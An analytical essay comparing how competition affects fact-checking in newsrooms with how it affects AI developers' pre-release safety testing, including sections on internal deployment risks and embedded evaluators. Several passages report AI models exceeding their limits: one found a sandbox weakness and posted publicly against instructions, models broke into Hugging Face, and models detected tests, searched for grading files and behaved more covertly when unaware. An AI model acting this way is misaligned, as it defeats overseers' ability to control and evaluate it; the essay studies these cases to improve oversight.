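Whether competition encourages checking depends heavily on how much news outlets gain by being first. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) provide evidence on this in *The Production of Information in an Online World*. They collected everything the main French news media published online in 2013, some 2.5 million documents, and used software to group articles about the same event into about 25,000 stories.

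When one outlet broke a story online, a second outlet published it within 22 minutes half the time, and within about four minutes a quarter of the time. Much of that speed came from copying. Only about a third of the text in these stories was original, and the fastest articles tended to contain the least original text.

A scoop seems to keep some of its value even when a rival can have the same words on its site in minutes. Cagé and colleagues estimate that the original third of the text accounted for between 45 and 61 per cent of what people read. They had visitor numbers only for whole websites, so for most of these estimates they used shares on Facebook and Twitter to work out which articles people were reading.

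They also found that breaking a story more than doubled an article's Facebook shares. That figure overstates the value of a scoop, because the study counts any article that breaks a story as entirely original, and this comparison adjusted for length but not for originality. Elsewhere in the study, articles with 50 percentage points more original text had about 40 per cent more shares, so originality could explain around half of the gain from breaking a story.

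Once another outlet has published a story, further delay does little harm. Publishing 41 hours after the first article, about as long as coverage of an average story lasts, reduced Facebook shares by only about 11 per cent. An outlet that has lost a scoop can therefore take time to check its story, much as Pant and Trombetta would hope. The temptation to skip checks is strongest before anyone has published the story.

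The model also assumes that readers notice who published first, and readers in France had little help with this. Excluding material from news agencies, only 3.4 per cent of articles named the competitor they had copied. Readers who visited several sites might work out the order, and online news readers used 2.35 outlets on average in a 2013 survey that Cagé and colleagues analysed. But when two versions appear four minutes apart, few people will see which came first. Pant and Trombetta acknowledge that technology may hide the order of publication, in which case competition in their model always discourages research.

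Outlets that produced more original work had larger audiences over the year, which suggests that readers learn which outlets to trust without tracking who published each story first. This is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, because a popular newspaper can afford more reporters. The software also measures originality rather than accuracy, so it would count a false exclusive as original.

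### What a first release is worth to an AI developer

Being first with a new kind of product has been a great advantage. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) reports that ChatGPT still had around 78.5 per cent of the mobile market for AI assistants in December 2025, three years after its launch, and attributes this partly to first-mover advantage. However, The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* reported a much lower share by June 2026. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

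ChatGPT opened a new market, whereas releasing the next model in a series two weeks before a rival brings only a short lead. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes the advantage passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, with OpenAI closing the gap again in April. The investor Tunguz estimates in *The AI Colander* (2026) that a top model keeps its place for about 41 days. In PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), analysts put the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months. Both estimates could be roughly right if a model that loses first place often stays near the top for months.

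A short lead affects the incentive to test in two ways. Suppose a developer earns extra money for each day it is ahead, and a rival's next release will end the lead on a fixed date. If the lead would have lasted 41 days, one more week of testing costs about a sixth of the extra money, compared with about 4 per cent for a six-month lead. But a 41-day lead is also worth less in total, so the developer loses less by missing it.

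Evidence suggests that AI companies lose little business when a rival releases a model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined daily use of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of them, around three releases in early 2025. Customers took up each new model within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of rival companies' models showed no obvious drop. The two Google releases seemed to draw little use away from any other model. Many apps on OpenRouter used several companies' models at once.

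Claude 3.7 Sonnet also attracted more use than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more than twice as much per unit of input text and its version without extended reasoning scored lower on a coding benchmark. Developers apparently had reasons other than price and benchmark scores to prefer it. Fradkin cautions that OpenRouter covers only part of the market and that programming and role-play make up much of its use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also new, and for part of the period it was available only in a limited free version.

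A study of mobile apps also supports this view. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) reported that every major release in the two years to December 2025 enlarged the overall market. In a growing market, a developer that launches two weeks late may lose some new customers but keep nearly all its existing ones.

Business customers seem to respond when one company's models are better for months. Anthropic had 41 per cent of the business spending in data from Ramp, a corporate card company, in May 2026, but OpenAI was growing faster two months later, according to Datasaur's *The AI Model Market Is Becoming a Rental Market* (2026). Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. These setbacks came from having a weaker product for months, and they don't show that delaying a good product by a fortnight would do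 similar harm.

Some customers keep using a model once they have settled on it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found older models still in use after their makers had released newer ones, plausibly because customers had already tested the old ones in their own software. PitchBook likewise argues that switching costs last longer than benchmark leads. This loyalty helps a late developer keep its existing customers, but it also increases the value of having a model available when a new customer chooses.

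a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, from a venture capital firm, suggests when that matters most. Development teams try each new release on problems that no earlier model could solve, and most leave if it doesn't help. The model that finally fits has a chance to keep them. If so, the scoop value is small for a routine upgrade and large for a release that makes a new kind of task possible. Unfortunately, a model with new abilities is also the one most likely to have new dangerous abilities, so developers would have the strongest reason to hurry when testing matters most.

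### Whether buyers can recognise careful testing

In Pant and Trombetta's model, coming second is a sign of care because both outlets receive their tips at the same moment. AI developers, however, finish training at different times. A company that launches a month after its rival may have tested for an extra month, or it may just have finished training a month later. Buyers can therefore learn little about testing from the order of launches, so the AI market is closer to the top row of the table than to the middle one.

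System cards could help competition reward careful checking. If every developer used them to publish how many days its testers had with the final version of a model and how many people worked on the tests, a careful company could show its care even if no rival had been careless. Buyers would still have to judge whether the testers had used those days well.

Customers would also have to care how carefully a model had been checked. A team choosing a model can find out in an afternoon whether it writes good code, but has no practical way to check whether it would help somebody make a nerve agent. The trade site VKTR lists trust among the reasons for switching models, along with performance, reliability and price, but there it covers things like data handling, governance and public controversies.

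Customers sometimes reward a company for publicly standing by a principle. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. That political dispute was widely reported. A longer test period gets no such coverage, and nothing comparable has happened after a developer took extra time over its evaluations.

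Investors seem to give less attention to published safety ratings. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that one safety grade for Anthropic fell to 1.7 in October 2025, and that the company then gained more than 900 billion dollars in value. Investors may have cared about safety but disagreed with the grade, or thought that rising revenue mattered more. Still, these figures show little sign that safety ratings had much influence on the company's price.

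Buyers must also find out, at least sometimes, whether a developer's claims were true. Pant and Trombetta's main result still holds if the truth sometimes stays hidden. Panova's model of news gives an idea of how often the truth must come out. Outlets in it are tempted to report what readers already expect, to look competent. Suppose readers are 85 per cent sure of the answer in advance, and a weak outlet's information is right 75 per cent of the time. By her formulas, a monopolist will report a surprising finding honestly only if readers have at least a 90 per cent chance of learning the truth. With two outlets, 71 per cent is enough, because readers who follow both will keep doing so if both report the same surprising finding.

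If readers start out only 80 per cent sure, competition does harm. A monopolist then reports honestly whether or not the truth ever comes out, but two competing outlets do so only if there is at least a 45 per cent chance that it will. Each outlet fears looking less competent than the other, because readers who see the two disagree follow only the one they trust more.

Users notice everyday faults in AI models quickly. If a coding model deletes customers' files, the customers will complain within hours, so competition probably does reward developers for preventing such faults. Poor testing for rare and severe harms is harder to detect, because most models will cause no visible catastrophe whether or not anybody tested them well.

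A monopolist has only its track record to show readers. Even if they expected every able outlet to do research, it would spend at most (1 − π)/(1 + π) on research, where π is the chance that an unresearched story is right. That limit is about 0.18 when π is 70 per cent and 0.005 when π is 99 per cent. Similarly, if 99 out of 100 lightly tested models caused no noticeable disaster, a developer would earn almost no reputation by testing for disasters, however bad the hundredth might be.

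## The view that the days before release are the wrong thing to measure

The people cited so far assume that a developer checks its model in the weeks before a launch, and they disagree about whether rivals shorten those weeks. Others think the number of days is a poor measure of safety, for very different reasons. Some believe automation has made long test periods unnecessary. OpenAI argues that limited use of a model uncovers faults that no test would have found. Apollo Research and METR worry about harm that could happen before anyone sets a launch date, which is a reason for more checking.

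### What automation speeds up

Suppose a developer's staff once spent eight weeks putting 2,000 questions to a model and marking the answers by hand. Software now does the same work in three days and repeats each question ten times, so the developer learns more in less than a tenth of the time. Anyone who compared only the lengths of the two test periods would wrongly conclude that the developer had rushed.

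This is a fair point about question sets, but testers learn less and less about the best models from short questions. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities models use in AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. To find out where a model fails, testers need tasks longer than it can manage, and most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February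 2026 progress report*.

Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to do them by hand to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt every task would take at least 3,200 hours in total and cost perhaps more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. With eight-hour tasks, the attempts would take 800 hours. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, the human hours needed for a 50-task test set would grow eightfold in a year.

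AI can't yet take over the work of designing evaluations. METR asked models to devise new ones, and its staff considered none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may soon improve at both tasks, given how fast their other abilities have improved.

This doesn't prove that developers need more days between the final checkpoint and the launch, since they can prepare the tasks in advance and a model may finish a 32-hour task in much less than 32 hours. Most of the work left for the test period is finding out why the model failed. A developer that attributes a short test period to automation should be able to say which tests it automated and who read the results of the others.

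### Learning from limited use

OpenAI opens a model to some users, watches what happens, fixes problems and then widens access, an approach it calls iterative deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the company's best example, a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff used the model under monitoring inside the company, and it did things that the existing tests hadn't caught.

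In one case, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, so a test based on their behavior would probably have missed the problem.

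OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can halt them. Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. OpenAI published no numbers, but reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

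The episode is good evidence that fixed tests miss problems, but weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public sooner, because the users were OpenAI's own staff and the company says testing before deployment remains essential.

Learning from use is safe only when the resulting harms are small, visible and reversible. The contest entry was small and visible, but OpenAI couldn't fully reverse it. It closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. This did no harm, because the method was a useful training trick. If the model had instead posted a way to break into a hospital's computers, anyone who had seen it could still have used it after OpenAI closed the page.

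Many ordinary faults meet all three conditions. For example, a coding model that breaks the layout of a customer's website causes an obvious problem that someone can soon fix. Help with a biological weapon meets none of them, because one case could be catastrophic, the developer might never learn of it, and withdrawing the model wouldn't remove what the user had already learned. Newsrooms depend on similar conditions when they cover an event live, publishing what they know and adding to it later. An editor who will do that with a football transfer may not do it with an accusation of murder.

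Gradual release also takes time. Suppose a fault appears once in a thousand long sessions and the first group of users runs 200 such sessions a week. The developer has an 18 per cent chance of seeing the fault in the first week and a 63 per cent chance within five weeks. It could find the fault sooner by admitting more users, but that would expose more people to any faults it had missed. A company worried about a rival's launch could rush these stages just as it could shorten a test period.

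### Risks that begin before release

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that powerful AI models can cause harm before they are released. Thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or an employee could misuse it. A model with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company. If a developer uses a model internally for months and tests it only just before release, the test comes too late to prevent harm during those months.

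The risk of theft is especially hard to remove because somebody may steal a model's weights for as long as the developer keeps them, even if it stops using the model internally and withdraws it from customers. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, improve their security, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

The comparison with journalism fails here because an unreleased model can write code and run experiments for its developer every day. An unpublished story usually does little harm, so a check just before publication comes in time.

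In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final-checkpoint tests couldn't have caught problems like this, because these problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An outsider who queries a finished model can't tell whether the company monitors every internal use of it, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

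Some evidence suggests that internal checks can be limited. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan also suspected that the evaluations companies publish hadn't matched how they used the models. He was inferring this from recent incidents, and he didn't tie the lack of testing to a specific one. METR has begun to investigate more directly. Wiblin describes in *Landmark new METR report* how, for METR's May 2026 report on unreleased models, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a hostile model might evade the company's control.

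Release still adds risks, because it gives strangers access to the model and some of them want to misuse it. METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary for that reason. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a schedule in which testers would examine a model when it first surpasses earlier ones during training, again after major updates, and again when outsiders build something that lets users get new abilities from it. The days before release would be only one of several testing periods. A developer that cuts them short still loses some testing, but an observer who counts only those days could miss a much longer period with no testing at all.

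### Models that suspect a test

Apollo's remaining objection to final-checkpoint testing is that models now often suspect they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), gave early figures showing signs of it in 1 to 2 per cent of cases with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 per cent with an experimental model. Models sometimes searched for the file that would grade them. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and fell when they added it, so a good test result may partly depend on how obvious the test was.

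Extra days of testing may not help if a model can tell tests from real use. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1 per cent of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies every test as real, 300 tests give about a 95 per cent chance of catching the deception. If it correctly classifies nine tests in ten, evaluators need about 3,000 tests for the same chance, which they could run with more time or more computers. If it correctly classifies every test, even a year of testing would not reveal the deception.

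Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators must allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically about them. That means finding evidence a model can't easily control, such as how it behaves in real work or what happens inside it. Apollo Research (2026) wants external evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

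A model's written reasoning is also useful to testers, because the model may say there that it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people can't read. A race could then weaken every later test, even if none of the tests got shorter.

### Evaluators inside the companies

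As a remedy, Apollo and others favour embedding evaluators in AI companies, where they can watch a model during training, see how the company uses it and question the people who built it. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so straight away. He compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

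More than a hundred researchers and other specialists then set out when they would consider embedded evaluators credible, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted several independent organisations embedded in each company, with the same access as its highly privileged employees and protection from retaliation over unwelcome findings. Companies could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or privacy.

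Anthropic moved first. On 15 October it announced, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a step that also fitted its pledge under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, which differ a good deal:

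| Organisation at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
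| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce, which is taking no payment, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. By 4 December, Apollo's head of research had also complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according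 to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Transluce's terms limit what the public can learn about any risk that begins before release. Its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, while the public will read only about released models, which outsiders could already test.

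Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the objection that even generous access may not settle much. An evaluator can work inside a company for months and still not know whether a model is safe. For example, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and acknowledged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Evaluators need a claim precise enough to test and a method that would show if it were false. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI, such as whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, are an attempt at this.

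Independence is another difficulty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that is also embedding evaluators at the company, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to the company, and has only as much authority there as Anthropic chooses to leave it. A banking supervisor's authority, by contrast, is backed by the state.

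### Whether a race could squeeze this kind of checking too

Embedded evaluators have one clear advantage in a race. If management brings a launch forward by a week, a team that has followed the model since training loses a much smaller share of its testing time than one that receives the model two weeks before release.

But competition already limits what such teams can tell the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, and said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain how the redactions affected them, but readers have to take more on trust than they would if Anthropic had no rivals.

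Earlier checking can also delay a company's use of a new model in its own research, which it may value more than the launch date. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The more a new model speeds up research, the more progress a company gives up by waiting two weeks, and the more tempted it is to cut that time short if a rival doesn't wait. Customers would notice a late launch but couldn't tell if a company had shortened the wait before internal use.

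A company under pressure could also keep its evaluators and ignore them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about development. The company could also narrow the evaluators' access, since OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the agreed terms. However, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Outsiders would then know about a refusal, though they might not learn that it had anything to do with a rival. They usually don't find out when a test period is shortened.

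## What hurry does to accuracy in newsrooms

The effect of racing on checking should be easier to see in news than in AI, because anybody can compare a published story with what happened. Researchers have been counting newspaper errors since the 1930s, but they still disagree about whether competition makes outlets rush. In Shahanaghi's model, rivals push outlets to publish before they have confirmation, while in Pant and Trombetta's, a rival can give an outlet a reason to take its time.

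Most of the research is about what journalists do when they are short of time, which isn't quite the same as racing a rival. A reporter with no rival can be short of time because the presses start at ten, or because the owner has laid off half the staff.

### What reporters drop when time is short

In *The Thirst to Be First*, Lewis and Cushion (2009) analysed 164 hours of daytime output from Britain's two main 24-hour news channels, Sky News and BBC News 24, recorded between 2004 and 2007. The channels labelled 250 items as breaking news. Reporters were on location for 16 per cent of the breaking items in the 2004 and 2007 samples, compared with 36 per cent of other items. Breaking news also featured far fewer people who knew something about the story, about 20 per 100 items compared with 71 per 100 across all news. Follow-up reports, for which the channels had more time, still featured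 only 35 per 100.

One morning in July 2004, news channels broke a Reuters story that a United Airlines flight had returned to Sydney after somebody tried to break into the cockpit. About an hour later, the story turned out to be wrong. The pilot had turned back because of a hoax note about a bomb. Meanwhile, Sky's anchor had filled the time by recalling a militant group's threat to turn Australia into "pools of blood".

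That story was wrong, but Lewis and Cushion didn't count errors, and a thin report can be accurate. A story that is five minutes old will also have fewer witnesses than one that is a day old, whether or not a rival is chasing it. But the newness of a story can't explain everything they found, because by 2007 more than half of the breaking items were predictable events such as court verdicts and scheduled announcements. In January 2006, both channels reported as breaking news that the Bank of England had left interest rates unchanged, as nearly everyone expected.

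The channels were competing over very small margins. In a further 300 hours of recordings, Lewis and Cushion found 63 stories that both channels had labelled as breaking. The two reports came within three minutes of each other in 43 of them, and none of the 63 contained any independent reporting. Few viewers probably noticed who was first. Readers may not care much either. *Which Factors Impact Engagement on News Articles on Facebook?* (2019) compared articles about the same event and found that publishing before other newspapers made no difference to the number of reactions, even within the first hour. However, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, who looked at shares in France, found a large gain from breaking a story. Editors behave as if being first matters. The Guardian's *Have 24-hour TV news channels had their day?* describes crews waiting for hours at a press conference because a rival that caught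 the start could claim to be "first", and the wait keeps those crews from checking anything else.

For *A Time of Uncertainty*, Reich and Godler (2014) interviewed reporters from 11 Israeli news organisations about how they had produced 1,023 news items. Reporters who spent less time on an item tended to use fewer sources (the rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match). They also relied more on public relations staff, who contributed to 53 per cent of the items that took 15 minutes and about 30 per cent of those that took three hours.

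The link with cross-checking was much weaker, at 0.13, and it disappeared in television news. More time didn't always mean more checking. Reporters cross-checked 11 per cent of items that took a quarter of an hour and 20 per cent of those that took three hours, but only 6 per cent of those that took 24 hours. The 24-hour items may have been features with little in dispute. Reporters may also get more time for certain kinds of story, in which case the extra time isn't what changes the reporting.

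Part of the reason may be that journalists have no standard checking routine to cut short. Poynter (2013) described interviews that Shapiro and colleagues conducted with 28 Canadian journalists about particular stories they had written. Almost all of them asked people to spell their own names, but otherwise their practices varied enormously. Some brought indexed binders of source material, while others had accepted a claim on one person's word. They tended to check small facts that were easy to settle and leave bigger, vaguer claims unchecked unless they were defamatory. Half had recently won an award for the work in question, so this wasn't a sample of bad journalists. The researchers had only the journalists' own accounts, and if anything, people would probably exaggerate how much they had checked.

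Researchers who watched journalists in eight Dutch newsrooms saw them check information repeatedly while working on a story. If that is typical, a reporter in a hurry checks less at several points, for example by making one phone call instead of two, rather than skipping a final verification stage. The reporter may not notice that they have checked less.

### What people in the news complain about

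The largest count of newspaper errors comes from asking the people quoted in the stories. Scott Maier, an American journalism researcher, sent articles from 14 US newspapers to a main source in each story and asked them to mark any mistakes. He published the results in 2005, and *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compares them with a European replication. Of the 3,287 Americans who replied, 48 per cent found at least one factual error, such as a misquotation or a wrong number. In Switzerland, 60 per cent of 504 sources did. Most of the errors were minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 7, the American sources rated the factual errors they found 2.8 on average.

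Those who found errors also gave their view of the cause, and could choose more than one:

| Cause given | US stories with errors | Swiss stories with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter didn't understand the subject | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Deadline pressure | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Insufficient research | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Confusing events | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| Laziness | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Pressure to scoop others | 6.7% | 7.0% |

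If these answers are right, ordinary deadlines cause nearly three times as many errors as rivalry does, and ignorance causes more than either. But the news sources who gave the answers can only guess what went on in the newsroom. In a 1982 study that Porlezza and colleagues cite, sources blamed haste, reporters blamed carelessness and editors blamed misunderstandings. The categories also overlap, since a reporter with another day might have come to understand the subject.

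The low figure for scoops has another possible explanation. The articles came from regional newspapers, and rivals were probably not chasing many of their business and culture stories. Pressure to scoop might cause errors in a large share of contested stories and still account for few of the errors in the whole paper. Neither survey separated contested stories from uncontested ones.

Older American studies give little support to the idea that seven decades of faster media made newspapers much less accurate. A table by Maier, reproduced by Stray, puts the share of stories with errors at 46 per cent in 1936 and 61 per cent in 2005, and Porlezza and Russ-Mohl read the series as a rising trend. However, the 2005 figure includes subjective complaints, such as a quotation taken out of context, which researchers only began to count in the 1960s. Counting only factual errors, the 2005 figure is 48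 per cent. The comparison is crude because the 1936 study covered only three local newspapers, and it doesn't cover the years since social media arrived.

### The health-care ruling of 2012

On 28 June 2012, the US Supreme Court ruled on President Obama's health-care law, including the individual mandate, a requirement to have health insurance. Tom Goldstein, a lawyer who ran a live blog that morning, reconstructed what followed to the second in SCOTUSblog's *We’re getting wildly differing assessments*. The account reflects well on his own blog, so he may not be impartial, but he interviewed the people involved and took his times from emails, tweets and video.

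The ruling was hard to read quickly. According to WGBH's *Tight Court Decision Produces Explosion of Emotion* (2012), it ran to nearly 200 pages, and almost nobody had predicted the legal grounds the court would choose. The official summary stated near the bottom of its second page that Congress's power to regulate commerce, the government's main argument, didn't justify the mandate. It explained on the third page that the mandate was lawful anyway, as a tax. The court's website crashed, so for about half an hour people outside the building depended on the reporters inside who had paper copies.

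| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:06:40 | The Chief Justice begins to speak, and court staff hand out the ruling |
| 10:07:32 | Bloomberg correctly reports that the court has upheld the law |
| 10:07:39 | Fox News puts up a banner calling the mandate unconstitutional |
| 10:07:44 | CNN puts up a banner with the same mistake |
| About 10:08:45 | SCOTUSblog correctly reports that the mandate survives |
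| 10:09:02 | Megyn Kelly of Fox tells viewers that SCOTUSblog contradicts her network's report |
| 10:10:20 | CBS reports the result correctly, and NBC follows within seconds |
| 10:11:03 | CNN removes its banner |
| 10:16 | NPR's news division lets its hosts broadcast the result |
| 10:19 | CNN publishes a formal correction, which Fox never does |

The producers for CNN and Fox had both stopped reading at the second page of the ruling. CNN's producer told his control room that the mandate looked dead and, when asked, agreed that they could report it. A couple of seconds later he reached the passage about the tax and said "Wait, wait". But CNN had connected its web and social media teams to the same call so that they could publish at once, and those teams had already sent out alerts with no hedging. The reporter on the courthouse steps was putting down her phone to go on air, which cut her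 off from the only colleague with a copy. The producer had noticed the problem within seconds, but CNN had left no time between the first reading and publication to act on it. An AI developer that schedules a launch for the morning after its last test report takes a similar risk.

Bloomberg was the fastest outlet, and it got the news right. It had three experienced court reporters at the scene, and they turned the page before they sent their alert. Bloomberg also had the most to gain from being first, because traders act on its reports. Shares in the country's largest private hospital chain rose by about 7 per cent while the conflicting news spread. Television viewers had little use for the news a minute sooner, since the mandate wasn't due to take effect until 2014. If outlets made more mistakes when they had more to gain from being first, we would expect Bloomberg to have got the news wrong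 and the television channels to have got it right. But Bloomberg also had more to lose from a mistake. In 2008 it had wrongly reported that United Airlines was filing for bankruptcy, and the airline's shares fell by 75 per cent before Bloomberg published a correction.

The slower outlets had mostly decided in advance how they would avoid a mistake. Goldstein was almost certain of the result after about 20 seconds. He spent another 40 reading the first sentence of every paragraph in the section on the tax, then made sure two colleagues agreed. He had muted the conference call on which other news organisations were listening so that he wouldn't feel them waiting. The New York Times put up a banner stating only that the court had ruled. NBC's correspondent read the decision while walking to his camera. A radio reporter who was live on air recalled in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he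 stalled.

CBS had asked a lawyer who had worked on the case to stand beside its correspondent, and he made the same error as CNN. He announced that the mandate was invalid after reading for 25 seconds, kept reading, and corrected himself 12 seconds later. CBS avoided broadcasting the error because the correspondent was busy reading the ruling herself. Another 15 seconds of reading would probably have prevented CNN's mistake, but expertise alone would not have.

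Rivalry's part in the mistake is less clear. CNN executives took Fox's banner as confirmation, and Fox executives did the same with CNN's. This is close to Shahanaghi's copycat effect, except that here neither network had confirmed anything. Readers added to the pressure. While Goldstein's team was still reading, one taunted the blog with "CNN was first, guys". When the blog then correctly reported that the mandate survived, some refused to believe it and others announced that they were leaving. But rivals also helped correct the mistake. Fox changed course because Kelly was watching a competitor's blog, and CNN's control room told its producer what the blog was reporting. With the court's website down, viewers in a country with one television network and no blog might have believed the wrong result for much longer.

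Nobody can know whether CNN would have waited if it had been the only network there. It had spent years making itself faster, presumably because it had competitors, but a monopoly set up the same way would have made the same mistake that morning.

On 18 April 2013, three days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the New York Post's front page showed two young men with bags and hinted that they were the bombers. Both were innocent, and one was 16. They later sued. A printed front page doesn't go out within seconds, so the editors had more time than CNN's producer to check whether the police suspected the pair. Fear of being beaten is a plausible motive, since every outlet wanted pictures of the suspects. But the Post may also have wanted a dramatic cover, as a tabloid would even without rivals.

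Both cases are famous because they went wrong. Nobody keeps a list of the times CNN rushed a story and got it right, so famous errors can show how hurry causes mistakes, but not how often it does.

### What more competitors do to a newspaper

Beth Knobel, whose findings Pant and Trombetta cite, examined 5,571 front-page articles from nine American newspapers, from April of every fifth year between 1991 and 2011. *Beth Knobel, The Watchdog Still Barks* (Sedlnitzky, 2019) reports that the share of front-page stories that held the powerful to account rose at seven of the nine. If competition were steadily crowding out careful work, investigative reporting should have suffered badly when news moved online. Knobel told Fordham University that the increase surprised her, because newspapers had shrunk and she had expected their watchdog role to fade.

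Her result is good evidence that slow, expensive reporting can survive in a faster market. But she counted investigations without checking whether they were accurate, and stories that take months are the kind least subject to pressure from a rival who might publish in the next five minutes. The two smallest papers each ran only three deep investigations in all the months she sampled. She also didn't compare papers that had more competitors with papers that had fewer. Sedlnitzky lists other reasons for the rise, including readers' demand for the truth and the data reporters can now find online.

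Cagé, who co-wrote the study of copied news in France, came much closer to isolating the effect of competition in *Media competition, information provision and political participation* (Cagé, 2019). She compared French counties where a new local newspaper opened with similar counties where none did, from 1944 to 2014. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the new paper caused the later changes. In counties where one opened, the average number of journalists per newspaper fell substantially, and the papers printed fewer articles and less hard news.

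*Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition* (Cagé, 2017), an earlier summary of the work, reports that existing papers lost nearly a fifth of their circulation, 38 to 43 per cent of their revenue and 19 to 35 per cent of their journalists. Some of those journalists moved to the new paper, but the county gained none overall, and two smaller newsrooms now sent people to the same events. The harm was greatest where readers had similar tastes and the papers competed for the same people, and it was small in more mixed counties.

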